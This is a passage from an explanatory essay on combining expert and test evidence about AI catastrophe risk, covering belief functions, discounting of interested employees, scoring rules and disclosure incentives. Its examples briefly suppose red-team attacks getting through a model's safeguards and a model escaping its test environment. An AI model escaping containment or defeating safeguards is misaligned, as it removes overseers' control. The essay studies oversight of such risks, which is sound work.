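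Lohn's formula ignores "don't know" and gives 0.120/(0.120 + 0.732), or 14%. Pearl would have the regulator start from her own prior probability and use the experts' answers as evidence. The regulator would multiply her prior odds by the plausibility of a catastrophe divided by the plausibility of no catastrophe, which is 0.27/0.88 = 0.30. A prior of 50% would fall to 23%, and a prior of 1% would fall to 0.3%. The second figure is hard to accept, because D's warning of a 20% risk has helped lower a prior of 1%. This happens because the calculation again treats any estimate below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe.

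The regulator could also compare the interval directly with her limit. If she requires further safeguards above 10%, she doesn't need to choose between belief (0.12) and plausibility (0.27), because both are over the limit. If the limit is 20%, the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. Acting on belief means that critics must show that the model is dangerous, while acting on plausibility means that the developer must show that it is safe.

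This choice also affects what a company gains by attacking its critics. If the company persuaded the regulator to ignore D, only B's discounted triplet would remain. Belief in a catastrophe would fall from 0.12 to 0.006, but its plausibility would rise from 0.27 to 0.71. Discrediting outsiders therefore helps the company if the regulator acts on belief, but if she acts on plausibility, the company has a reason to provide reassurance that she can trust.

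## How do belief functions separate measured evidence from expert opinion?

Belief functions separate measured evidence from expert opinion only if the assessor builds each mass function in a way that suits its source and records her doubts about that source. A mass function has the same form whether it comes from measurement or opinion, so a regulator who reads that the belief in a catastrophe is 0.12 and its plausibility 0.27 can't tell whether those numbers come from laboratory tests or an employee's impressions.

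### Three contrasts behind two words

Writers on evidence use "objective" and "subjective" for three different contrasts:

| Objective | Subjective | What the contrast is about |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Testimony | Where the evidence comes from |
| Reliability | Importance | Why a source counts for more or less |
| Randomness | Ignorance | Why the answer is uncertain |

Whether evidence comes from measurement or testimony doesn't determine whether it concerns randomness or how reliable it is. For example, an employee who says that a safeguard fails one time in twenty is giving testimony about randomness. A badly designed laboratory test gives measurements of low reliability.

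*Maximum Likelihood Evidential Reasoning* (Yang and Xu, 2025) uses simulated medical records to illustrate three kinds of uncertainty. Among patients with the same test results, some have the disease and others don't, which is randomness. For other patients, nobody knows whether they have it, which is a form of ignorance. The tests and records may also contain errors, so even a result that points clearly to one answer may not be fully reliable. The paper's method represents these three separately, whereas a single percentage would combine them.

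### From a count to a mass function

Suppose testers attack a model's safeguards n times and get through k times, and the assessor wants a triplet for whether the next attack will succeed. The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives one:

- for: k/(n + s)
- against: (n − k)/(n + s)
- don't know: s/(n + s)

The constant s is usually 1 or 2, and works like a few extra attacks whose results nobody saw. With s = 2, the triplet changes as the test grows:

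| Attacks | Successes | For | Against | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.873 | 0.002 |

After 800 attacks, the assessor has little ignorance left about the success rate, but she still can't predict whether the next attack will succeed, because the outcome is random. Her choice of s is a judgement, but it matters less as the number of attacks grows.

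An employee's statement has no sample size. If employee B puts the chance at 12.5% and the assessor gives her a reliability of 0.3, her triplet is [0.04, 0.26, 0.70]. The 0.70 stays the same however often B repeats her estimate, and falls only if the assessor learns more about B, for instance from seed questions. If B hands over a log of 80 attacks, the assessor can build a triplet from the log instead, but the assessor still depends on B for the log's accuracy.

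Confusing randomness with ignorance can produce a serious error when two tests are combined. Suppose two teams each attack the safeguards 18 times and get through once. Each test alone gives [0.05, 0.85, 0.10]. Pooling the counts gives two successes in 36 attacks, so the belief that the next attack will succeed is 0.05 and the plausibility is 0.11. Dempster's rule gives 0.01 and 0.02, because it treats each low success rate as a separate reason to think that the next attack will fail. But the second team's result only confirms the rate the first team found. Counts of the same random event should therefore be added, and Dempster's rule should be used only for questions that have a fixed answer.

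### When the employee has read the test report

One such question is whether a new model can carry out a certain cyberattack without help. Suppose the model tried the attack in a test and failed. Of 18 earlier models that failed this test, later use showed that 16 lacked the ability and two had it. With s = 2, the triplet for "the model can do it" is [0.10, 0.80, 0.10].

B says there is a 2% chance the model can do it. With a reliability of 0.3, her triplet is [0.006, 0.294, 0.7]. Combining it with the test by Dempster's rule lowers the belief from 0.10 to 0.07 and the plausibility from 0.20 to 0.15. The reduction is reasonable if B has evidence of her own, such as weeks of trying the model on similar tasks. If she got her 2% from reading the test report, the calculation counts the test twice.

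| Evidence used | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Test and B, with reliability 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Test and B, with reliability 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If B only repeats the test, the first row is correct, and the error grows as the assessor trusts her more. Her honesty doesn't reduce the error, because an accurate report of the test result is still the same evidence. Dempster's rule needs distinct evidence. Klein and Colot's *Automatic discounting rate computation using a dissent criterion* defines two pieces of evidence as distinct if forming beliefs from one doesn't restrict the beliefs that someone could form from the other.

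The cautious rule would avoid this double counting, but it would also discard anything B had learned from weeks of experience. The assessor would do better to get B's estimate before she sees the test result, or to ask what she knows beyond the report and build a triplet from that alone.

Yang and Xu instead measure the overlap between sources, using cases where both gave an answer. Their simulated records include 900 people without the disease who took both a saliva test and a blood test. The saliva test was wrong for 60 of them and the blood test for 40. Both tests were wrong for the same 20 people, but if the errors were independent, that number would have been less than three. An analyst who treated two positive results as independent would therefore judge them to be about seven times as strong as they are. To do the same for B, an assessor would need her estimates and the test results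 for many models whose abilities later became clear.

Another weakness of the record of 18 models is that it reflects how common the ability was among earlier models as well as how good the test is. Yang and Xu avoid this by comparing rates within groups. Among the people who took both tests, the saliva test was positive for 95% of those with the disease, 7% of those without it and 45% of those whose condition was unknown. Rescaling these rates to add up to one gives a triplet of [0.648, 0.045, 0.307] for a positive result. The triplet doesn't depend on how rare the disease is, so a doctor can account for rarity separately.

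### Reliability or importance?

Smarandache, Dezert and Tacnet (2010), in *Fusion of sources of evidence with different importances and reliabilities*, define reliability as a source's ability to give the right answer and treat it as an objective property. They consider importance subjective because the person who designs the analysis decides how much each source should count. In their example, the president's voice counts for more at a meeting than a scientist's, although the scientist is more reliable on the subject.

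Reliability and importance need different discounting methods. Reliability discounting moves part of a source's support to "don't know", while importance discounting moves it to the empty set, which stands for no answer at all. With a factor of 0.3, both turn B's [0.02, 0.98, 0] into 0.006 for and 0.294 against. The remaining 0.7 represents ignorance under reliability discounting, but under importance discounting it is support the analyst has chosen not to use.

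Importance discounts have no effect under Dempster's rule. If B's importance is 0.3 and outsider D's is 0.8, every product of their masses is multiplied by 0.24. The rule then divides by the total of these products, so the factor cancels. Smarandache and colleagues therefore use a different rule, PCR5, which returns each conflicting product to the two claims that caused it, in proportion to their masses. If one source gives 0.6 to a claim and another gives 0.3 to an incompatible one, the conflict is 0.18, and PCR5 returns 0.12 to the first claim and 0.06 to the second.

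For B's 2% and D's 20%, PCR5 gives:

| Treatment of B and D | For | Against | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Importance of 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Reliability of 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

If the assessor suspects that B's stake has affected what B says, she should discount for reliability, because her doubt is then visible in the result. An importance discount limits B's influence without treating B's answer as doubtful. A regulator might use one if it considers B perfectly trustworthy but decides that a company's staff shouldn't have much influence over a ruling on the company's own product, because the public wouldn't otherwise accept the ruling. If the assessor used an importance discount for suspected bias, she would hide her suspicion, because the result contains no ignorance.

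Yang and Xu's evidential reasoning rule gives each source a weight, w, and a reliability, r. In the simplest case, the share of a source's support that counts is w/(w + 1 − r), so a weight of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.3 give 0.42. Du and Zhong (2020), in *Generalized combination rule for evidential reasoning approach and Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence*, object that weight stops mattering when a source is fully reliable, because the share is then always one. The regulator in the last example therefore couldn't limit B's influence. They also object that a source with no reliability still affects the result. If its weight is one, for example, half of its support counts.

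In their 2025 version, Yang and Xu partly avoid these objections by redefining weight. They concede that the earlier rule lacked explicit definitions, and now define weight as the probability that an answer is true when the source points to it. They estimate this probability from data, so their weight is closer to what Smarandache and colleagues call reliability than to importance. An assessor who uses a weight from one method in another may therefore be using the wrong quantity.

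### Discounting only the reassurances

Ordinary discounting assumes that an unreliable source's statement is irrelevant, as Mercier, Quost and Denœux (2006) explain in *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework*. It therefore treats bias as noise. This fits a broken thermometer, but employees with a stake in the outcome probably err mostly in one direction.

Mercier and colleagues' contextual discounting lets a source's reliability depend on the truth. The assessor asks how far she would doubt B if a catastrophe were coming (α₁), and how far she would doubt B if it weren't (α₂). With two possible answers, the new triplet is:

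- for: (1 − α₂) × for
- against: (1 − α₁) × against
- don't know: everything else

α₁, the doubt about B in a dangerous world, reduces her support for safety because an employee who would be reassuring even in a dangerous world gives the assessor little reason to rule that world out. If α₁ is 0.7 and α₂ is zero, B's [0.02, 0.98, 0] becomes [0.02, 0.294, 0.686]. Her support for safety falls from 0.98 to 0.294, while her support for danger stays at 0.02.

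For B this makes almost no difference in practice, because there is so little warning to protect. After combination with D's discounted triplet, both methods give a belief of 0.12 and a plausibility of 0.27. The choice matters much more if an employee says something that her company wouldn't like:

| Employee's estimate | Ordinary discounting, reliability 0.3 | Contextual discounting, α₁ = 0.7 and α₂ = 0 |
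|---|---|---|
| 2% | [0.006, 0.294, 0.700] | [0.020, 0.294, 0.686] |
| 40% | [0.120, 0.180, 0.700] | [0.400, 0.180, 0.420] |

Combining the employee's 40% estimate with D gives a belief of 0.17 under ordinary discounting and 0.30 under contextual discounting. The higher figure seems right if her incentives all favored a lower estimate. For a question about AI in general, where an alarming answer might also help the company, α₂ should be above zero. If the assessor sets α₁ and α₂ equal, contextual discounting gives the same result as ordinary discounting.

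Contextual discounting can also shift an estimate by the same amount as a bias correction in log-odds. Lohn's formula, which ignores "don't know", turns B's new triplet into a probability of 0.02/0.314, or 6.4%, so setting α₁ to 0.7 has multiplied her odds by 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3. An α₁ of two thirds would multiply them by three and turn 2% into 5.8%, as the threefold correction did. With the log-odds correction, the assessor would have to lower the employee's influence separately, whereas contextual discounting lowers it in the same step by adding ignorance.

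An analyst still has to choose α₁ and α₂. Mercier and colleagues say that such rates can come from experts or be learned from cases with known outcomes, by choosing the rates that bring the plausibilities as close as possible to what happened. Suppose an employee gave a 12.5% chance to each of twenty events, and six of them happened. Their method would set α₁ to 0.2 and α₂ to zero, which raises each event's plausibility to 30%, the observed frequency. Based on her record, the analyst would therefore weaken only her reassurances. But the same α₁ would raise B's 2% to a plausibility of 22%, so a rate learned from common events can be far too large for rare ones.

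### Sources that may lie

*Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion* (Pichon, Dubois and Denœux, 2012) extends Shafer's discounting to sources that may lie, such as an employee who is hiding something. A relevant source knows about the question, and a truthful one reports what it knows. The assessor accepts what a relevant and truthful source says, accepts the opposite if the source is relevant but lying, and learns nothing from an irrelevant source.

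Suppose B says that the model has never escaped from its test environment. The assessor is 90% sure that B would know and, if she does know, 80% sure that she is telling the truth. The assessor therefore assigns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to "it has never escaped", 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to "it has escaped" and 0.10 to "don't know". Ordinary discounting with a reliability of 0.72 would put the remaining 0.28 on "don't know". Allowing for lies therefore gives the assessor some support for an escape.

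This works for a yes-or-no statement but not for a percentage. The opposite of B's 2% is 98%, but an employee who lowers an estimate from 5% to 2% doesn't believe the risk is 98%. With the same figures for relevance and truthfulness, the model would raise the belief in a catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.19, mostly because of that 98%.

The later paper *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms* (Pichon, Mercier and colleagues, 2015) covers cases where what is known about a source's quality depends on the true answer. This matters for employees, since few people would lie to make their employer look worse. If B would lie only to conceal an escape, she would deny one whether or not it had happened, so the assessor can learn nothing from her denial but could still believe an admission.

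The accounting researchers Srivastava, Mock and Turner used belief functions to model the risk that an auditor's independence is compromised, given both the threats to it and the safeguards against them. An assessor could treat B in a similar way. Suppose B's shares in the company give 0.6 support to "her stake has affected her judgement", with the other 0.4 assigned to "don't know". Safeguards, such as pay that doesn't depend on the release, give 0.5 support to "it hasn't". Dempster's rule combines these into 0.43 for "affected", 0.29 for "not affected" and 0.29 for "don't know".

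The assessor could then use 0.29 as B's reliability, which is close to the earlier guess of 0.3. Mercier and colleagues show that discounting depends only on the belief that a source is reliable, so "don't know" lowers B's weight as much as proof of unreliability would. With no evidence of safeguards, her reliability would be zero and her estimate would be ignored. That seems too harsh, but it gives a company a reason to document its safeguards. The 0.6 and the 0.5 are still someone's judgements, but they are easier to debate than a bare 0.3.

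### How objective is reliability?

*New evidential reasoning rule with both weight and reliability for evidence combination* (Du, Wang and Qin, 2018) describes reliability as objective and absolute, and illustrates it with a source's record of correct answers. That description suits a sensor or a weather forecaster, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so any reliability an assessor gives B on this question is an opinion about B. The α₁ of contextual discounting is even harder to check, because it describes how B would behave if a catastrophe were coming.

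Even in fields with better data, the reliability figure often comes from judgement. *Application of Evidence Theory to Construction Projects* (Adair and Jaeger, 2014) also describes reliability as objective, but a team of three construction experts assigned the reliability values in its case study, which compared the risks of building shopping malls in three countries. The sources included government documents, and Adair and Jaeger noted that a government commenting on its own country's political risk was probably biased.

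A formula can replace the assessor's judgement of individual sources with an assumption. Klein and Colot calculate each source's discount from its distance from the average, assuming that the majority is right. On the panel of four, whose average is 8.25%, the first round of their method would discount D, the outsider who gave the highest estimate, by 12%, A by 7%, B by 6% and C by 2%. As with a trimmed mean, a company could shift the result away from both outsiders' estimates by sending more staff.

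A developer's interests can affect measurements too, since the developer often chooses which tests to run, how much help to give the model and which results to publish. Suppose a model that can carry out an attack still fails a given test 20% of the time, while a model that can't carry it out fails every time. A single failure is then five times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. But if the company ran five independent versions of the test and published only one that the model failed, the evidence would be much weaker. A capable model would fail at least one of the five 67% of the time, so the published failure would be only 1.5 times as likely from an incapable model.

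If an assessor can't find out how many tests the company ran, she could apply contextual discounting to its measurements as well as to its employees' opinions, weakening the reassuring results and leaving the alarming ones at full strength. She would have much less reason to do this if the company had announced every test beforehand and published all the results.

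## What can be learned from an expert who gains by shading the answer?

An expert shades her answer when she reports something other than what she believes because of what she stands to gain or lose from the report. An assessor can try to pay her enough to make honesty worthwhile. If that is impossible, the assessor can work out what someone with her incentives would say if the risk were high and what they would say if it were low, then compare her actual answer with both.

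### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on her forecast and what happens. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes an obvious rule that fails, in which she is paid the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes a risk is 10%, an honest report earns her 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 on average, while a report of zero earns 0.90. Anyone who believes a risk is below 50% does best under this rule by calling it impossible.

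The quadratic or Brier score, used earlier to measure forecasters' errors, avoids this. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) turns it into a reward, 1 − (y − q)², where q is the reported probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). If the forecaster believes the probability is p, her expected score is:

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting her belief. But the penalty for small lies is tiny. If she believes 10% and says 2%, she gives up 0.08² = 0.0064 of the prize on average, or $6.40 out of $1,000.

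### What a stake does to the report

Now suppose that a high answer costs the expert something. Let s be the largest payment the score can earn her, and let c be her cost for each unit of reported risk, where one unit is the whole distance from 0% to 100%. Her expected payoff is the score above times s, minus cq. Setting its derivative to zero gives −2s(q − p) − c = 0, so her best report is:

q = p − c/(2s)

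If employee B loses $100 of bonus for every percentage point of risk reported, c is $10,000. With a prize s of $62,500, c/(2s) is 0.08, so B does best by reporting 2% when B's true estimate is 10%. To limit the shading to one percentage point or less, the assessor must set s to at least 50c, which is $500,000 for a bonus that varies by only $10,000.

The formula subtracts the same eight percentage points from every belief, so it distorts low estimates the most. A belief of 50% becomes 42%, which understates the odds by a factor of 1.4, while 10% becomes 2%, which understates them by a factor of 5.4. Beliefs of 1% and 8% both become zero. An assessor who knew the formula could add eight points to a report of 2%, but she couldn't recover the belief behind a report of zero.

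The logarithmic score, the other well-known proper rule, doesn't have this problem. The score is s × ln(q) if the event happens and s × ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so nobody who thinks the event possible will report zero. If c is twice s, an expert who believes the risk is 10% reports 3.4%, and one who believes it is 1% reports 0.33%. Both understate the odds by a factor of about three. The log-odds correction used earlier for the panel therefore works much better for experts shading against a logarithmic score than against a quadratic one.

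### Stakes in the decision

An employee may care only about what the regulator does, not about each percentage point of the estimate. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he gains by exaggerating the chance of rain.

The same thing can happen at a regulator's limit. Suppose the regulator will demand further safeguards if B reports a risk above 10%, and B loses $200,000 if it does. Even with a Brier prize of $1 million, B gains by reporting just under 10% whenever she believes the risk is between 10% and about 55%. At 55%, the misreport lowers her expected score by 0.45², or about 0.2, so she loses about $200,000 in expected prize money, which is as much as she saves.

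Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honest reporting the expert's best choice only if it cancels what the expert gains from the decision. The mayor would pay the forecaster an ordinary proper score but deduct the value of the family's booking whenever he chose the hall. The regulator would pay B her score and add $200,000 whenever it demanded safeguards. If it underestimated her loss by $10,000, she would still shade her report when her true belief was between 10% and 20%. Boutilier shows that this distortion shrinks as the decision-maker learns more about the stake. The errors also do limited damage, because they occur mostly near the limit, where the two decisions are almost equally good.

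Keeping the limit secret reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. Boutilier advises asking experts whose interests agree with the decision-maker's, whose stakes are small compared with what the decision is worth, or who can be ordered to answer. The last group could include company employees, but if their interests have already shifted what they believe, neither an order nor a payment will correct it.

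### Stakes in the event

An employee may also hold shares that would become worthless if the catastrophe happened. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) analyses stakes of this kind. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the employee however rich she is, the shares don't distort her report, because their value, unlike the bonus, doesn't depend on her answer.

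Most people value an extra dollar more when they are poor. A payment that arrives after the expert's shares have collapsed therefore works like insurance, and she can increase it by reporting a higher risk. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after the event as it would otherwise, she does best under a small Brier payment by reporting twice the odds she believes, so she reports 18% when she believes 10%. Her shares then give her a reason to overstate the risk, although owning shares usually gives her a reason to understate it.

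The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that analysts could ignore such effects if they kept the payments small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that small payments are not enough unless the rest of the expert's fortune is independent of the event. Paying in lottery tickets deals with an expert's dislike of risk, but it fails for the same reason if she has another stake in the event. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) calls preferences that depend on what happens "a very difficult problem", citing the 1988 paper on them.

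### Why nobody can be paid on a catastrophe

Human extinction would leave nobody to collect the payment, and money might be worth little after a lesser catastrophe. Suppose outsider D believes the risk is 20%, and the assessor offers a prize of up to $1,000, scaled by the Brier score. If D is paid whatever happens, he earns $840 on average by saying 20% and $804 by saying 1%. If he expects to be paid only when there is no catastrophe, his average earnings are 0.8 × $960 = $768 for saying 20% and 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 for saying zero, so the Brier score rewards him for calling the catastrophe impossible.

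*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) adds that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-run substitutes for the outcome are hard to find. A reward that depends on what happens by 2100 can't motivate anyone who wants to be paid this decade.

Warnings may also prevent what they predict. Imagine that safeguards would cut a 20% risk to 2%, and that the regulator imposes them whenever D's estimate exceeds 10%. If D honestly reports 20%, the expected squared error is 0.052. A report just above 10% has an expected squared error of about 0.026, because it still triggers the safeguards and is closer to the remaining risk. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds that strictly proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty in two general classes of such cases. It describes a simple set of rules that would restore the incentive if someone could audit experts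 and penalise them for lying, with larger lies more likely to be audited. The auditor would therefore need to know something about the true probability.

### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers instead of the event. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest recruiting people with strong records, dividing them into separate teams, and paying each person more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

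The method depends heavily on that expectation. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these agreements is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the careful modelling, and that careful modelling leads everyone to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

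In their main experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. Karger and colleagues randomly offered them prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, or prizes drawn by lot:

| Basis for the prize | Median error, main measure | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
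| Accuracy (Brier) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Lower numbers are better, and zero is the average error in the lottery group. Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes for single best estimates, and slightly worse when the measure covered each person's whole range (p = 0.03). But the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on what happened, so participants were predicting the forecasts of people who had a reason to be right. Nobody on a panel about extinction would have that reason. The participants also had no stake in the oil price or the number of infections.

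Karger and colleagues admit that forecasters could be lazy, collude with a friend on the other team or expect the others to be biased. To deal with expected bias, they suggest using forecasters known for accuracy, but this would be hard to arrange for a panel of AI developers' staff because nobody has published their scores. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster's best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say, so a bigger prize makes the answer worse when a group shares an interest. For example, if an employee believes 5% but expects her colleagues to say 1%, she reports 3% if she cares equally about truth and the prize, and 1.4% if the prize matters nine times as much to her.

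Confidential information is also a problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But no outsider will find a test result that a company has kept secret. An employee who has to predict outsiders' answers should therefore ignore that result, even though it may be the main reason for asking her. She could be matched with colleagues who also know the result, but they share her interest in the outcome.

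The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament scored long-range questions by how well participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters did better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Some of the superforecasters' advantage may have come from knowing how their own community thinks.

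### A truth serum for surveys

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted earn higher scores. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to the geometric mean of its predicted frequencies. If 30% of staff say that a model is dangerous and the average prediction was 20%, "dangerous" scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and "safe" scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13.

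The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks the model is dangerous will usually expect more colleagues to call it dangerous than someone who thinks it is safe would. She will therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate how many people share her answer, so her honest answer is the one most likely to score well. She can believe this even if she knows she is in the minority.

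Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested it against payments to exaggerate. They asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list, one third of which were inventions. Some participants received money for every item they claimed to know, some received rewards based on the truth serum, and some received both:

| Incentive | Invented items "recognised" (133 people, 10 cents per claim) | Invented items "recognised" (117 people, 25 cents per claim) |
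|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Payment to exaggerate | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum worked without information about which items were fake, which is encouraging. But Weaver and Prelec deliberately made honesty more profitable than overclaiming. In the version that paid 10 cents per claim, someone who claimed to know everything would have earned about $4 more in recognition payments, while the truth serum offered a one-in-three chance of $25, worth about $8 on average. A regulator would need to offer far more to outweigh an employee's financial interest in their shares.

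The truth serum also rewards sincere mistakes. Even when the serum determined their pay, 54% of participants said they recognised "interjunction", an invented grammatical term that resembles "interjection". It would likewise reward an employee who has honestly come to underestimate a risk.

Some participants were paid only to exaggerate and had heard nothing about the truth serum. Its formula would have given them a higher score for claiming to know an invented item (0.23) than for not claiming to (0.08). So the score favours honesty only if enough people are honest. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees privately think a model is dangerous, but everyone expects only 2% to say so. If only one does, "dangerous" has a frequency of 1% and scores ln(0.01/0.02) = −0.69, while "safe" scores slightly above zero. Each of the 40 therefore scores higher by answering "safe" when the others do too.

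The predictions can be useful even without payments. Prelec and two colleagues proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. MIT News reports that this made 21.3% fewer errors than majority votes on subjects including state capitals and skin diagnoses. The results would be harder to interpret in a company. If all 16 employees in Anthropic's survey had said "no" but predicted on average that four colleagues would say "yes", the method would have treated the unanimity as support for "no". An assessor worried about pressure on employees might instead suspect that four of them had hidden their doubts.

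### Vague messages and conspicuous silence

When payments can't make an expert honest, the assessor has to interpret what she says. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much a biased adviser can communicate when her statements carry no reward or penalty in themselves and nobody can check them. Suppose a model's danger could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and an employee wants the regulator's estimate to be 10 points too low. If the regulator took her numbers literally, she would subtract 10. If the regulator added 10 to correct for this, she would subtract 20. Each larger correction would lead her to subtract more, so she can't credibly communicate an exact number.

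A vague statement can be credible. In this example, the employee can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator estimates 85 if she says "above" and 35 if she says "below", the middle of each range. If the true danger is exactly 70, she wants an estimate of 60, which is 10 points too low and equally far from 85 and 35. She therefore has no reason to lie, whether the danger is above or below 70. If she wanted the estimate to be only 5 points too low, she could distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at 53 and 87. If she wanted it 25 points too low or more, she could communicate nothing. Her reassurances always cover a wider range than her warnings, so the regulator learns less from them.

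Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the adviser knows the truth and that the listener knows the size and direction of the adviser's bias. Neither assumption holds for AI catastrophe, because no employee knows the true probability and the direction of her bias can change with the question. The model also assumes that the adviser shades her answer deliberately, so it doesn't apply when an employee believes her own reassurances.

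Companies can communicate more by disclosing facts that others can check. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied people who can withhold facts but can't falsify them. Suppose a safety test grades models from 1 (safest) to 5, with each grade equally likely. If every developer stayed silent, a regulator would assume the average grade of 3, so developers with a 1 or 2 would publish. The silent developers would then have grades from 3 to 5, averaging 4, so those with a 3 would publish too. Those with a 4 would follow, and the regulator could conclude that a silent developer has a 5.

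This reasoning fails when the regulator doesn't know whether a developer ran the test. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and the test identifies them perfectly. If every developer runs it, silence means the model is dangerous. If only half run it, all the developers of dangerous models still stay silent, but so do half the developers of safe ones, and silence raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45) = 18%. If one developer in ten runs it, the figure is 11%. A developer might also keep a good result private because the details would help attackers or competitors. If every developer had to register its tests beforehand, silence would be much more informative. Registration would help less with a statement such as "we judge the risk to be very low", which is an opinion that nobody can verify.

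Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between interested parties can make up for a regulator who isn't very sceptical, as long as someone always gains by revealing the missing fact. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan compared one biased adviser with two who speak in turn. A second adviser never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. If the advisers can also answer each other, they may reveal everything.

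This is a reason to pair employee A on the panel with an outsider who would gain by proving her wrong, rather than with employee B. But both of Krishna and Morgan's advisers know the truth, while C and D haven't seen the company's internal tests. Opposed interests are much more useful if both sides can see the same records, because a campaigner who can't examine A's evidence can say he doubts it but can't show where it is wrong.

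### What a warning against interest is worth

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from a company's new model is high, meaning above the regulator's limit, and asks one employee whether it is. Because speaking up would hurt the employee's career, staff call the risk high only 30% of the time when it is high. They also call it high 2% of the time when it is low, through error or excessive caution. These percentages are invented to illustrate the calculation.

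A warning is 0.30/0.02 = 15 times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. It multiplies the assessor's odds by 15, from 1/9 to 15/9, which raises the probability of high risk from 10% to about 63%. Most employees would be reassuring in either case, so a reassurance is 0.70/0.98 = 0.71 times as likely if the risk is high and lowers the probability only to about 7%.

The result changes completely if alarming statements help the company, for example by advertising how powerful its model is. Suppose staff then call the risk high 90% of the time when it is high and 60% of the time when it is low:

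| What pays | Probability after a warning | Probability after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance (30% and 2%) | 63% | 7% |
| Hype (90% and 60%) | 14% | 3% |

When the expert gains by hyping the risk, the reassurance is the statement against interest, and it moves the assessor's log-odds more than three times as far as the warning does.

The strength of a warning as evidence depends mostly on how often staff give false alarms. If they called a low risk high 10% of the time instead of 2%, a warning would raise the assessor's estimate to 25%, not 63%. Some people sincerely expect disaster from every model. Their warnings are equally likely whether the risk is high or low, so the warnings carry no information, no matter how much the speaker loses by giving them.

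The assessor's estimate should also depend on how she came to hear the warning. The 63% applies if she picked the employee in advance. If she instead waits for anyone in a company of 100 to speak out, and the employees decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will do so even when the risk is low. Learning only that someone has warned the public would then raise her estimate from 10% to 11%. She would learn much more from the number of warnings, since she should expect about 30 if the risk is high and two if it is low.

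A large number of reassurances can be just as misleading. If 16 employees independently said that the risk was low, the assessor's estimate would fall from 10% to 0.05%. But if the same pressure would have kept all of them from reporting a high risk, their 16 answers are no more informative than one, and the estimate should fall only to about 7%.

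## Should interested experts disclose, step aside or take another role?

An institution that needs experts with a stake can ask them to declare it, keep them off the panel, or let them supply evidence and arguments while other people set the probability. Most institutions ask for at least a declaration, which takes little effort and excludes nobody. The assessor then knows that an expert's estimate may be biased, but experiments show that declaring a stake can also change the estimate.

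### What advisers do once they have disclosed

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away and read an adviser's suggestion. Estimators earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one version, estimators could read about the adviser's incentive for high estimates in a note in large type under the suggestion.

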